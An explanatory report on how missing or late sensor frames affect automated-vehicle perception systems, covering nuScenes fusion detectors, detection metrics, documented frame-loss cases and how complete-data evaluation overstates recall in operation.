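# Missing sensor inputs and the evaluation of perception systems

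## What does a multi-sensor perception system do, and how is its accuracy measured?

A perception system is the part of an automated vehicle or robot that uses sensor readings to estimate what objects are nearby, where they are and how they are moving. Planning software uses this estimate to choose a path and a speed. Most automated vehicles carry several kinds of sensor, usually some mix of cameras, lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) and radar (which uses radio waves). Engineers call each kind of data a modality, and fusion means combining several modalities into one estimate.

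Researchers mostly measure the accuracy of such systems on recordings in which every sensor delivered its data. In traffic, a vehicle needs an estimate just as much when a lens is dirty or a lidar reading fails to arrive. How well a score from the recordings predicts accuracy on the road depends on how the system uses its sensors and which moments the score includes.

### From twelve sensors to one list of objects

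*nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) introduced a public collection of driving recordings that is now one of the most widely used in the field. Human drivers took two small electric cars, each carrying six cameras, one lidar and five radars, through Boston and Singapore. The company behind the project, nuTonomy (later Motional), selected 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each. At one moment in such a drive, a pedestrian might be crossing the street about 30 metres ahead.

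The six cameras together cover the full circle around the car and take 12 images a second. An image records colour, edges and texture, which is usually enough to tell a pedestrian from a post. It doesn't record distance, because each pixel captures only the light arriving from one direction, so a small object close by can fill the same pixels as a large one far away. *SARFusion* (2026), which presents a design for combining cameras and lidar, is one of many papers that start from this ambiguity, and it lists distant, partly hidden and weakly textured objects as the worst cases. Cameras also depend on the available light, so they perform worse in darkness and low sun.

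The lidar measures distances by spinning 20 times a second, sending out pulses along 32 beams and timing their reflections. Its measured positions are accurate to about two centimetres at ranges of up to 70 metres, but the points quickly become sparse with distance. In the nuScenes recordings, an object three metres away can contain 12,000 laser points, while one at 80 metres contains at most 100. Thin objects such as bicycles return few points at any range.

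Radar reaches further, up to 250 metres, and measures speed directly from the shift in frequency of the returning wave (the Doppler effect). But it measures only speed towards or away from the sensor, so the pedestrian who crosses at a right angle produces almost no shift. Radar also produces very few returns, around ten at most for an object 50 metres away, and *A Survey of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception for Embodied AI* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that they hardly describe an object's outline.

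*Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* (Wei, Qin and colleagues, 2025), a review of fusion methods, rates the three modalities in bad conditions. The table lists these ratings beside the nuScenes equipment.

| | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number on the car | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Readings per second | 12 | 20 | 13 |
| Measures directly | colour and texture | distance and shape | distance and speed |
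| Performance in rain | poor | medium | high |
| Performance in fog | poor | poor | high |
| Performance at night | medium | high | high |

These are one-word judgements, not measurements. Still, the fog row matters for anyone who relies on one sensor to substitute for another, because fog degrades both cameras and lidar.

The twelve sensors in nuScenes do not all take their readings at the same time. The car triggers each camera when the lidar sweeps past the centre of that camera's field of view, so the image and the laser points show the same part of the street at nearly the same time. Each camera takes 12 images for every 20 lidar rotations, so some rotations have no matching image. *nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025), a later account of how the dataset came about, explains that the radars do not support synchronisation. They take 13 readings a second, so the nearest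 radar reading can be almost 40 milliseconds away from any given moment.

Software then corrects for the car's own movement. To place a laser point in a camera image it chains three transformations, which apply from right to left:

$$T = T_{\text{camera} \leftarrow \text{car}} \; T_{\text{car at } t_c \leftarrow \text{car at } t_l} \; T_{\text{car} \leftarrow \text{lidar}}$$

The rightmost transform converts from the lidar's position to a fixed reference point on the car. The middle one accounts for how far the car moved between the lidar's timestamp $t_l$ and the image's timestamp $t_c$, and the leftmost converts to the camera's position. None of them corrects for the movement of other objects. A vehicle crossing at 10 metres a second travels half a metre during a single lidar rotation.

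### Where the sensors meet

Once the readings agree in time and place, the software has to combine them, and designs differ mainly in how early they do it. Wei and colleagues write this as the order of three operations. Let $D_i$ be the raw data of sensor $i$. $E$ extracts features (numerical summaries that a neural network learns to compute), $H$ turns features into detections, and $G$ does the combining. The final output $Z$ is then one of these:

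$$\text{Data-level fusion:}\quad Z = H(E(G(D_1, \dots, D_m)))$$

$$\text{Feature-level fusion:}\quad Z = H(G(E(D_1), \dots, E(D_m)))$$

$$\text{Decision-level fusion:}\quad Z = G(H(E(D_1)), \dots, H(E(D_m)))$$

A data-level system might draw the radar points into the camera image before any network processes it. In a decision-level system, each sensor has its own detector, and the last step merges their lists of objects. Wei and colleagues describe the feature-level design as the most widely used today. A vague outline in the image and a handful of laser points may each be too weak to count as a detection but convincing together. A feature-level system can combine them, whereas a decision-level system may discard both before merging. However, a feature-level system never produces a camera-only or lidar-only list, and everything after $G$ works on a mixture that normally contains every modality.

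The software needs a common layout to combine features from different sensors, because camera images and laser points are arranged very differently. Many current detectors use a bird's-eye-view grid, which is an overhead map of the area around the car, divided into square cells. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Progressive Bird's-Eye-View Perception for Safety-Critical Autonomous Driving*, call it a mainstream approach, particularly for fusion. The alternatives lose more information. If the software projects laser points into the image, two points at very different depths can end up side by side. If it attaches image features to the laser points instead, it leaves most of the image unused. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *BEVFusion*, report that fewer than 5% of camera features match a laser point with a 32-beam lidar.

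BEVFusion is an influential detector of the grid type. A network reduces each of the six camera images to a grid of 32 by 88 feature pixels. For each pixel, it estimates the probability of each of 118 distances, in half-metre steps from 1 to 60 metres, and places a copy of the feature at each distance along the camera's line of sight, weighted by that probability. The software then pools the resulting points, about two million in all, by combining those that fall into the same cell (0.4 metres on a side, for example), whatever their height. Lidar features already have positions in space, so flattening them onto the same grid is simple, and the two maps match cell by cell. A further network processes the stacked maps, taking neighbouring cells together, partly because poor distance estimates leave camera features slightly out of place. For the pedestrian at 30 metres, the camera features may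 spread over several cells along the line of sight, and the laser points help to show which cell is correct.

The last stage marks the likely centres of objects of each class and estimates their size, heading and velocity. It outputs a list of detected objects, each with a confidence score used to rank the detections.

BEVFusion as published uses no radar. Designs that pair radar with cameras may combine their data on the overhead grid or in the camera's perspective. *Boosting Instance Awareness via Cross-View Correlation with 4D Radar and Camera* (2026) proposes a model that joins the two views.

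### Scoring the list

Scoring a detector requires a record of which objects were present. The nuScenes annotators labelled two frames per second, called keyframes, marking every object with a three-dimensional box and one of 23 classes. The detection test merges similar classes and drops rare ones, leaving ten. A detection counts as correct if it has the right class and its centre is close enough, on the ground plane, to the centre of a labelled object not already matched to another detection. Many earlier tests required the detected and labelled boxes to overlap by some fraction. Caesar and colleagues dropped that rule because a pedestrian's box is so small that a modest error in position leaves no overlap.

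Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its detections that are real. Suppose a keyframe contains ten labelled objects and the detector outputs nine boxes, of which seven each match a different object and two match nothing. Recall is 7/10, or 70%, and precision is 7/9, or about 78%. If recall is low, the car may drive towards something it has not detected, and if precision is low, it may brake for an object that isn't there.

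Both numbers depend on how much confidence the system demands before it accepts a detection. In the same invented scene, they might move like this:

| Minimum confidence | Boxes output | Correct | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5 | 5 | 100% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 9 | 7 | 78% | 70% |
| 0.2 | 14 | 8 | 57% | 80% |

Average precision, or AP, removes the choice of threshold. It is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the threshold falls, scaled so that a perfect detector scores 1. The nuScenes version leaves out the parts of the curve where either quantity is below 10%, since they are mostly noise. It calculates AP separately for each class $c$ in the set of ten classes $C$ and for each matching distance $d$ in the set $D$ of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres. The mean of these 40 values is the mean average precision, mAP:

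$$\text{mAP} = \frac{1}{|C|\,|D|} \sum_{c \in C} \sum_{d \in D} \text{AP}_{c,d}$$

A box 1.5 metres off therefore counts as a miss at the two stricter distances and a hit at the two looser ones.

Beyond this, mAP ignores whether the detector got the speed or the heading right. The nuScenes Detection Score, NDS, adds these. For detections within two metres of the true centre it takes the average errors in position (metres), size (the fraction of non-overlap once the boxes share a centre and heading), heading (radians), velocity (metres per second) and attributes such as standing or sitting. It caps each error $e_k$ at 1 and combines the five with mAP, which has half the weight:

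$$\text{NDS} = \frac{1}{10}\left[5\,\text{mAP} + \sum_{k=1}^{5} \left(1 - \min(1, e_k)\right)\right]$$

Two early detectors, the lidar-only PointPillars and the camera-only MonoDIS, had almost the same mAP on the test scenes (30.5% and 30.4%) but different NDS (45.3% and 38.4%). Most of the NDS gap comes from velocity. PointPillars had an average error of 0.32 metres per second, which gives a score of 0.68 out of 1, while MonoDIS had an error of 1.55, which is over the cap and scores 0. Despite their similar mAP, the detectors also differed widely on individual classes. PointPillars was far better on cars (68.4% against 47.8%) but far worse on bicycles (1.1% against 24.5%). Some of the bicycle gap may come from training, since MonoDIS was trained on rare classes more often than their natural share, but bicycles also reflect few lidar pulses, so one would expect a lidar-only detector to do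 worse on them.

Combining cameras and lidar gave much higher accuracy than using either alone. Liu and colleagues reported in 2022 that BEVFusion scored 70.2% mAP and 72.9% NDS on the test scenes with both sensors present. In the same comparison, the lidar detector CenterPoint scored 60.3% mAP and the camera detector BEVFormer scored 44.5%. Those two detectors were trained for the sensors they had, so their scores do not show how BEVFusion would perform with its lidar switched off.

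In the definition of recall, "real objects" means labelled objects, and the labels come from the sensors. nuScenes includes an object only if at least one lidar or radar point falls on it. Fong and colleagues acknowledge that this can be unfair to camera-only detectors, which are penalised for missing objects that lidar or radar registered but no camera could show. nuScenes also evaluates detection only up to about 50 metres, as Gupta, Kanjani and colleagues (2022) point out in *Far3Det*, a study of long-range detection. They found that almost half of the objects beyond 50 metres contain no lidar points.

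### Which moments count

Of the 1,000 nuScenes scenes, 700 are for training, 150 for validation and 150 for the final test. Each scene has about 40 keyframes, so the validation set has roughly 6,000. The sensor data in a keyframe are aligned by design, because *A Gentle Introduction to nuScenes*, from Scale AI, defines a keyframe as a frame in which the timestamps of all the sensors are very close together, and the dataset's makers left out scenes that they could not align.

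For each keyframe, the detector may use sensor data from the preceding half second (ten lidar rotations). The evaluation software matches the detector's output only to that keyframe's labels. It then pools the results from all keyframes, ranks each class's detections by confidence and computes AP. Because the pooled results are not ordered by time, ten misses scattered over ten scenes lower AP as much as ten consecutive misses of one pedestrian. nuScenes has a separate tracking test that includes a measure of the longest gap during which a tracker loses an object, but mAP and NDS include no such measure.

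A perception system on the road is scheduled to deliver an output at regular intervals, perhaps ten times a second, whether or not its inputs have arrived. In this report, each of these times is a scheduled moment, and it is a complete moment if every sensor has delivered a current, unobstructed frame. A frame can be slightly old and still count as current, because a camera that takes 12 images a second delivers one every 83 milliseconds, so its newest image can be that old when nothing is wrong.

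Complete-data evaluation scores a system only at moments when all its sensor data is complete. Continuous-operation evaluation scores it at every scheduled moment of a run, including those when a sensor is missing, blocked or late. The standard nuScenes test is close to the complete-data kind, and researchers who study sensor faults generally report it as a baseline. For example, in *MetaBEV*, Ge, Chen and colleagues test their detector on what they call "complete input modalities" and, separately, on simulated faults.

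A hypothetical second of driving shows how the two can differ. It has ten scheduled moments with ten objects at each, and the lidar frame is missing at two of those moments. At each of the eight complete moments, the system outputs ten boxes, nine of them correct. At each of the other two, it either continues with the cameras and finds five objects, or outputs nothing.

| Evaluation | Moments scored | Objects | Found | Recall |
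|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete-data | 8 | 80 | 72 | 90% |
| Continuous-operation, cameras carry on | 10 | 100 | 82 | 82% |
| Continuous-operation, no output without lidar | 10 | 100 | 72 | 72% |

Every row describes the same system and the same drive. The rows differ only in which moments are scored and what the software does when the lidar frame is missing. Precision would not reveal the third case, because a system that outputs nothing makes no false detections, so 72 of the 80 boxes are correct whether or not the two empty moments count.

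## How do sensors lose data in operation, and how often?

In the hypothetical second of driving above, two of the ten lidar frames never arrived. On a real vehicle, a frame can go missing or lose its value at many points between the street and the detector. The few measurements of how often this happens range from almost no loss to more than three quarters of all frames.

A dropped frame is a frame that was due but never reached the perception software. An outage is an unbroken run of dropped or unusable frames from one or more sensors.

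### From the sensor's surface to the detector

Mud, insects or condensation on a lidar's window can block its laser pulses. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) sorts the faults of cameras, lidars and radars by cause, and dirt and water on the outer surface can affect all three. This kind of blockage is called occlusion, although the same word often describes one object hiding another.

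Weather and light can spoil a frame even when the sensor's window is clean. Low sun saturates a camera, fog scatters laser pulses, and a layer of water on asphalt absorbs them, so parts of the road surface are missing from the lidar data. In all these cases the frame may still arrive on time with a valid timestamp, so software that only counts frames would not detect the problem.

Parts inside the sensor housing wear out. An ageing laser diode shortens a lidar's range, and a worn scanning mechanism can narrow its field of view. Failing timing electronics make the lidar drop whole frames, and vibration can loosen a connector that carries power or data. Sometimes a sensor stops working entirely. The only camera on the test vehicle in *CARE* (2026), a study of adaptive lidar sensing, failed and delivered no images for an entire session in a garage.

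The frame then has to reach the computer, often over an Ethernet network that it shares with the cameras, and cameras can fill a network quickly. *Development and Validation of an Integrated LiDAR-Camera System for Real-Time Monitoring* (2026) describes a rig for underground mines whose camera takes images of 1,936 by 1,464 pixels, up to 43 times a second. If each pixel takes one byte, the camera alone produces

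$$1936 \times 1464 \times 43 \times 8 \approx 975 \text{ million bits per second,}$$

which is nearly everything a gigabit link can carry. The researchers ran the camera at 35 images a second instead (about 794 million bits) to keep the flow through the network switch stable. When traffic exceeds what a switch can forward, it stores the surplus briefly and then discards packets. A lidar frame consists of many packets, so the loss of a few can leave a hole in it.

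On the computer, a driver program assembles the packets into a frame and passes it to the middleware, the software that carries messages between programs. Many research vehicles use the ROS 2 (Robot Operating System 2) framework. *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes how a frame moves through it. The software converts the frame to a standard message type, packs it into bytes, transports it, unpacks it and rebuilds it in the form the receiving program needs. Each step takes processor time, and messages wait in queues along the way.

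Those queues have a limited length, which is easy to set wrong. *A Numerically-Robust ROS 2 Port of iG-LIO* (2026) describes a program that estimates a vehicle's movement using a lidar and a motion sensor. The initial version kept only the five newest motion readings and did not require guaranteed delivery. For a sensor that takes 200 readings a second, five readings cover only 25 milliseconds. Whenever processing fell behind, readings disappeared or arrived out of order, without any warning. This was one of two faults that made the program crash.

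The developers switched to guaranteed delivery and lengthened the queue to 2,000 readings, but gave the lidar a queue of only ten. With a very long queue, a program that falls behind may process old frames.

Finally, the detector may be too slow for its sensor. A lidar that spins 20 times a second delivers a frame every 50 milliseconds. If the detector needs 60 milliseconds per frame and always takes the newest one, it processes about 16.7 frames a second and skips one in six, even though the network and the middleware have lost nothing. Engineers often choose to skip frames because a detector that processed every one would fall further behind. The margin can be small. In the garage session in *CARE*, when synthetic images replaced the dead camera's, the slowest 1% of frames took about 98 milliseconds or more to process, against a limit of 100.

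### What running systems have lost

The most severe measured loss occurred in the Indy Autonomous Challenge, where university teams race identical driverless cars, each with three lidars, six cameras and three radars. *Fast and Modular Autonomy Software for Autonomous Racing Vehicles* (Saba, Adetunji and colleagues, 2024) describes a failed qualifying run for the January 2022 event in Las Vegas. Each lidar scanned 20 times a second, but the detector received fewer than five frames a second, and the gap between frames often exceeded half a second. At a motorway speed of 30 metres a second, a car travels 15 metres in half a second.

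The team had recently added a program that merged the scans of all three lidars and corrected them for the car's movement. It was supposed to receive three matching scans at once, but under full load the middleware and the library that grouped the scans frequently dropped some. A requirement for complete sets makes losses multiply. If each lidar's scan arrives with probability $p$, independently of the others, a complete set arrives with probability $p^3$. For a quarter of the sets to survive, $p$ must be about 0.63:

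$$0.63^3 \approx 0.25$$

On these assumptions, losing 37% of each lidar's scans is enough to lose 75% of the merged frames. The actual loss on each lidar may have been different, because Saba and colleagues report only the merged result and an overloaded computer is unlikely to drop scans independently.

The problem appeared only when the whole system was running, so the team did not discover it until the qualifying run. Timing the detector might not have exposed it either because, as Saba and colleagues point out, each frame that arrived may still have produced a detection within about 50 milliseconds. The following season, with a new computer and revised software, the detector ran at the full lidar rate about half the time and, for most of the rest, missed no more than one frame in a row. The team still used the same model of lidar, so the earlier loss is weak evidence about lidars in general.

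In *er.autopilot 1.0*, Raji, Caporale and colleagues (2023), a rival team with the same model of car, report that reading the six camera streams alongside the other sensors repeatedly led to more dropped lidar packets. Sometimes a lidar failed completely and the team had to reboot the system. The team had already limited the cameras to ten images a second at reduced resolution to avoid saturating the network. For the races, it left out the cameras because it considered the lidar detections the most reliable. The case shows that running one sensor can make another lose data, but the team gives no loss rate.

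Losses can also be steady and easy to miss. Couto, Antonelo and Zipperer (2026), in *A Hardware-Partitioned micro-ROS Mini-Vehicle for Operator-Supervised Neural Driving*, built a miniature car that sends camera images over Wi-Fi to a desktop computer, which chooses the steering and speed. They configured the system to record ten frames a second, but over twelve autonomous sessions totaling 727 seconds, it recorded only 7.5 to 7.9 and lost the other 20 to 25% without reporting it.

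Couto and colleagues attribute most of the missing frames to how the desktop software selected frames. The radio was probably not the main cause, since they measured a loss of only about 1% for command messages on the same link. The longest gap in a session ranged from 0.4 to 1.04 seconds. The car never crashed, but it was driving at 0.15 metres a second, so it moved at most 16 centimetres during the longest gap. It also had a safety timer that cut the motors after half a second without a new command.

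Recordings from a four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1, contain much longer interruptions. Smitterberg and Chen (2026), in *A Practical Proprioceptive Data Collection Utility for the Unitree Go1*, analysed 51 recordings, 58 minutes in total, of joint positions, body movement and foot forces. New readings normally arrived about every 20 milliseconds. The intervals between them fell into these groups:

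| Interval between new readings | Share of intervals | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 15 to 25 milliseconds | 98.8% | normal delivery |
| 35 to 50 milliseconds | 0.9% | one missed packet |
| 50 milliseconds or longer | 0.2% | a longer interruption |

The last row includes stalls of 10.5 and 49.4 seconds. The files are not enough to determine their cause because the logging program did not save the robot's packet and error counters. Without those counters, a network failure looks the same as a stalled robot or a frozen laptop. Smitterberg and Chen have since added the counters to the program.

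*Performance evaluation of a ROS2 based Automated Driving System* (2024) reports very low packet loss on a full-size vehicle with several cameras and lidars on its roof, in the configurations it tested. This suggests that heavy loss is not inevitable with ROS 2. The result concerns messages between programs, so it doesn't rule out dirty lenses or a detector that skips frames.

### Runs of losses and shared causes

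An average loss rate hides how the missing frames are spread over time. Suppose the miniature car had lost each frame independently with a probability of 25%. A gap of 1.04 seconds at ten frames a second means nine consecutive losses. The expected number of such runs in the 7,270 frames due over the twelve sessions would be

$$7270 \times 0.75 \times 0.25^9 \approx 0.02$$

If the losses were independent, a gap of that length would occur on average once in about fifty repetitions of all twelve sessions. It occurred in the first set, which is good evidence that the losses were not independent.

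The robot recordings are even more lopsided. The two long stalls are two of roughly 157,000 intervals, but together they last 59.9 seconds, or 1.7% of the recorded time. Counting interruptions would make them look negligible. Road data also contain runs of missing readings. The driving dataset *Boreas Road Trip* (2026), for example, has rare gaps of up to 0.4 seconds in its motion-sensor data.

Sensor losses often come in a row because their causes persist. Mud stays on a sensor's window until something removes it, and an overloaded computer keeps dropping messages until the load falls. Possenti and colleagues' software for simulating sensor faults can reproduce this pattern by scheduling faults in bursts, meaning contiguous intervals of faulty frames. The objects around a vehicle have much longer to move unobserved during ten losses in a row than during any one of ten losses spread over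 a minute.

Sensors can also fail at the same time. Engineers install several kinds partly so that one can cover for another, but this backup is less useful when their outages coincide. Suppose a camera and a lidar are each unavailable 1% of the time. If their outages are independent, both are missing 0.01% of the time, or 0.36 seconds per hour of driving. If every outage has a common cause that disables both, they are missing together 1% of the time, or 36 seconds per hour.

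The data losses on the racing cars had common causes of this sort. In the failed qualifying run, some cameras delivered only about one image a second because of wrong bandwidth settings, while the overloaded software dropped lidar scans. Saba and colleagues' car therefore relied mainly on radar, which covered only the area ahead. On the rival car, the cameras and lidars shared limited capacity, so trying to use more sensors made the best one less dependable. A fourth lidar would probably not have helped either car much, and might have increased the load.

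Light and weather can also degrade several sensors at once, even if the sensors share no electronics. Fog degrades both cameras and lidar. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) includes physical tests in which strong light overexposed a camera and interfered with a lidar at the same time. The tests used a real vehicle to try to reproduce scenarios in which a fault had already led to a safety violation in simulation. On average, strong light on both sensors reproduced the violation in 92% of cases, compared with 60% for an occluded camera lens. Because the scenarios were chosen for their bad outcomes, these percentages indicate how harmful the faults can be, not how often drivers encounter them.

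### The lack of figures from road fleets

None of these loss rates is a reliable estimate for cars on public roads. The racing teams were changing prototype systems days before an event, and the miniature car depended on a consumer Wi-Fi router. The robot recordings contain no camera or lidar data. Researchers are also more likely to write about lost data when it has caused them trouble, so the published cases are probably worse than typical.

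Research papers do not appear to contain an outage rate from any operator of a road fleet. Operators may well have such figures in internal records, safety reports or filings to regulators. (The robotaxi company Zoox has published a timing log from a vehicle, which belongs with the discussion of late data below.)

The closest substitute is a hardware failure rate. *CATS* (2025), which models trust between cars that exchange sensor data, cites an estimate that 10% of lidars fail over ten years, or about 1% a year. This figure is second-hand and leaves out lidars that were temporarily dirty or lost frames to an overloaded computer, so it can't be converted into a share of driving time with incomplete inputs.

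Designers of robustness tests have little evidence for deciding how common each fault should be. *The RoboDrive Challenge* (Kong, Xie et al., 2024), a report on a competition for perception systems with corrupted inputs, justifies the competition's three types of lidar failure by their "certain likelihood to occur" but gives no figure for that likelihood.

An operator can measure the rate on its own vehicles, but where it records the data affects which losses it sees. *ros2probe* (2026) compared the messages that a program received over a lossy network with those saved by rosbag2, the usual ROS 2 recorder. At a loss setting of 10%, the program missed 9.2% of messages and the recorder missed a similar 11.1%. However, the network delivers a separate copy to the recorder, and only 9% of the messages that the program missed were also missing from the recording.

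Out of 1,000 messages, the program would have missed 92, but the recording would contain about 84 of those. It would also lack about 103 messages that the program did receive. Replaying that recording to evaluate a detector would therefore test it with the wrong messages missing. The *ros2probe* tool avoids this mismatch by capturing the network traffic addressed to the receiving program.

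## Why can a score on complete data overstate performance in operation?

The raw recordings for a driving dataset have gaps in the sensor data, but the people who prepare the dataset remove most of them before anyone scores a detector. They discard incomplete stretches, fill them in, or never select them for labelling. If a system would have detected fewer objects during the discarded stretches, its score is higher than its accuracy on the road. The difference can range from a fraction of a percentage point to most of the score, and it can be calculated with simple arithmetic.

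### How gaps leave the data

Researchers recorded KITTI, a well-known dataset from 2011, by driving a station wagon around Karlsruhe with four cameras, a lidar and a combined GPS and motion sensor. Geiger, Lenz and colleagues report in *Vision meets Robotics* that they excluded the runs that had no GPS signal. This may matter even when evaluating an object detector, which doesn't use GPS, because GPS tends to fail in particular places. The car in *Boreas Road Trip* had no satellite connection for about 50 seconds in a tunnel, and tall buildings disturbed its signal on a city route. If KITTI's excluded runs were similar, leaving them out also removed difficult streets. All of the KITTI driving took place in daytime, and Geiger and colleagues left night, tunnels, fog and rain for future recordings.

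The link to the GPS and motion sensor sometimes failed for about a second, or roughly 100 readings. The researchers filled these shorter gaps by linear interpolation, using a straight line from the last reading before the gap to the first one after it, and marked the affected rows. A car on the road can't do this during a gap, because the first reading after it hasn't happened yet.

KITTI's benchmarks have few gaps in their lidar data. By a third-party count, all 14,999 images in the object detection benchmark have a lidar scan, as do 19,099 of the 19,103 images in the tracking benchmark. All four missing scans are from a single drive of 447 images. The object detection benchmark includes 287 images from that drive, but apparently none of the four without scans.

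The motion-sensor gaps in *Boreas Road Trip* came from a bug in the team's driver software. During a gap of 0.4 seconds, four lidar scans can arrive without a motion reading. The team published the raw file with its gaps so that researchers could develop algorithms that tolerate them, and also an "infilled" file, made by linear interpolation, for tests with ideal data. One of the 128 lidar beams consistently reported distances that were too short, and the team published the scans only without that beam's points. A vehicle in traffic would have kept using those points until someone noticed the fault.

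Other datasets exclude whole stretches of driving because one sensor's data is incomplete. *OmniHD-Scenes* (2024) cut its recordings into 30-second clips, counted the frames from each sensor and removed the clips with missing data, which left 1,501 clips. It attributes most of the gaps to sensor malfunctions or manual operations. In the *Canadian Adverse Driving Conditions Dataset* (2020), one of eight cameras failed to deliver 15 images during a drive, and the team did not choose that segment for labelling.

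*BATON* (2026), a dataset about drivers switching between manual and automated driving, handles gaps more openly. It has front video for 777 of its 781 routes. It keeps the other four in the collection with a note and excludes them only from tasks that need the video. *WildDepth-v2* (2026), a collection of animal recordings, similarly reports that 19,716 of its 22,348 radar frames have both a matching colour image and a matching lidar scan. A test that required all three would leave out 12% of the radar frames. Readers can therefore see how much such a test would omit, but the 12% isn't necessarily a failure rate, because a sensor that starts recording late also leaves frames without a match.

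In statistics, complete-case analysis means analysing only the records with no missing values. It's popular because it is simple, and it sometimes gives the right answer.

### The size of the overstatement

Suppose that a period of driving contains $N$ objects, counting each object once for every scheduled moment at which it is present. A share $c$ of them appear at complete moments, where the system's recall is $r_c$. The rest appear at incomplete moments, where its recall is $r_i$. The system therefore finds $cNr_c$ objects at complete moments and $(1-c)Nr_i$ at the others. Dividing the total by $N$ gives the recall in operation:

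$$R = c\,r_c + (1-c)\,r_i$$

A complete-data evaluation reports $r_c$. It exceeds $R$ by

$$r_c - R = (1-c)(r_c - r_i)$$

For the earlier hypothetical second of driving, in which the cameras kept working without the lidar, this gives 0.2 × (90 − 50) = 8 percentage points, which matches the table there.

$c$ is a share of objects, not of time. If 5.8% of moments are incomplete but each contains twice as many objects as a complete moment, about 11% of all objects appear at incomplete moments. This could easily happen if a computer drops frames when the street is crowded.

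Now take a car with twelve sensors, like the one in nuScenes, and suppose that each sensor drops 0.5% of its frames, independently of the rest. If objects are equally common at all moments, then

$$c = 0.995^{12} \approx 94.2\%$$

A small loss rate per sensor therefore leaves 5.8% of moments incomplete. If recall is 95% at complete moments and 60% at incomplete ones, recall in operation is 93.0%. The score on complete data overstates recall by only two percentage points, but the car misses 7.0% of objects instead of 5.0%, an increase of about two fifths.

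The 60% is an invented figure, and a team that has only tested on complete data won't know the real one. It can still work out limits, because $r_i$ must lie between 0 and 100%:

$$c\,r_c \;\le\; R \;\le\; c\,r_c + (1-c)$$

The limits differ by $1-c$, so they are close together when the outage rate is low. The table shows them for the twelve-sensor car, then for a car whose sensors all fail at once.

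| Outages | Incomplete moments | Recall at those moments | Recall in operation | Objects missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 5.8% | 60% | 93.0% | 7.0% |
| Independent, worst case | 5.8% | 0% | 89.5% | 10.5% |
| Independent, best case | 5.8% | 100% | 95.3% | 4.7% |
| All twelve together | 0.5% | 0% | 94.5% | 5.5% |

When outages are common, the limits are too wide to be useful. If $c$ is 25%, roughly as in the racing car's failed qualifying run, and recall is 95% at complete moments, recall in operation could be anywhere from 24% to 99%.

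The last row of the table shows a weakness in recall itself, because average recall is higher for a car that few engineers would prefer. If all twelve sensors always drop their frames at the same moments, only 0.5% of moments are incomplete, and recall in operation is higher than in the first row. But this car receives no sensor frames for a total of 18 seconds in every hour, while the car with independent losses has at least eleven working sensors 99.8% of the time.

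In practice, $r_i$ is an average over many availability patterns (combinations of working and missing sensors). When one frame is missing on the twelve-sensor car, the lidar is the source only one time in twelve. A missing radar may hardly affect a detector, so 60% could be too pessimistic for this car, unless its software discards the whole set of frames whenever one is missing.

### A measured case

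Spetlik, Vinklárek and colleagues (2026), in *CoHelix*, report all the numbers the formula needs. They estimated how fast the four propellers of a small drone were turning, using an event camera, which records changes in brightness at individual pixels instead of taking whole images. They measured the share of time each estimate stayed within 2% of the true speed, counting a missing estimate as a failure. Like recall, this share is a fraction of a fixed total, so the formula applies exactly.

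One of the researchers' thirteen recordings had nine gaps, totaling 664 milliseconds, within 3.5 seconds. They defined a recording as damaged if it had more than half a second of complete silence in any five seconds, and applied this rule before looking at any method's output. They left the damaged recording out of their main result and also reported the result with it included.

| Method | Twelve intact recordings | Damaged recording | All thirteen | Overstatement (percentage points) |
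|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoHelix | 62.94% | 21.68% | 59.69% | 3.25 |
| HelixTrack | 39.75% | 15.30% | 37.83% | 1.92 |
| EventPro | 22.22% | 9.11% | 21.19% | 1.03 |

The weight of the damaged recording follows from the formula. For CoHelix it is

$$1-c = \frac{62.94 - 59.69}{62.94 - 21.68} \approx 7.9\%$$

The other two rows give the same weight because the researchers scored every method over the same periods. The order of the methods doesn't change either. But the score on complete data overstates performance most for the most accurate method, because it had the most accuracy to lose.

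Here the "incomplete" part is an entire recording of about 29 seconds, although less than one second of sensor data was missing. If the researchers had removed only the gaps, $1-c$ would have been far smaller, and the poor results from the rest of the recording would have counted as performance on complete data. The formula holds for either definition of "incomplete", as long as $c$, $r_c$ and $r_i$ all use the same one.

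### Why the formula fails for mAP

Recall splits exactly into a part from complete moments and a part from incomplete ones because, at a fixed confidence threshold, detections at one moment don't affect whether an object at another counts as found. Average precision doesn't split this way because it depends on a single ranking of the detections from all moments. A confident false detection at an incomplete moment lowers the precision at every correct detection ranked below it, including those from complete moments.

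Suppose, for example, that a detector is tested at one moment with complete data and one with incomplete data, and that two objects are present at each. With complete data, it finds both objects, with confidences of 0.9 and 0.8. With incomplete data, it outputs one false box and two correct ones with lower confidence than the false one. For simplicity, AP here is the average of the precision at each correct detection in the ranking.

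| Confidence at the incomplete moment (false, correct, correct) | AP, complete moment | AP, incomplete moment | Mean of the two | AP, both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.7, 0.6 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.89 |

The separate scores are identical in the two rows, but the combined score is 0.68 in one and 0.89 in the other. The combined score also depends on whether the detector becomes less confident when a sensor is missing, so it cannot be calculated from $c$ and the two separate AP values alone. Finding the mAP for a whole drive requires pooling the detections from all its moments and recalculating.

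NDS has this problem too, since half of it is mAP. Its error terms add another problem because they cover only the objects the detector found. If losing the lidar makes a detector miss distant objects it used to locate poorly, its average position error may fall.

### Why the data are missing

Whether discarding incomplete records does harm depends partly on why they are incomplete. In 1976, the statistician Donald Rubin distinguished three mechanisms by which data go missing. Researchers still use his names for them, although one is misleading.

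Data are *missing completely at random* if the chance of losing a reading does not depend on the scene. For example, a lidar with a faulty timing circuit might drop one scan in 200, whether the road is empty or crowded.

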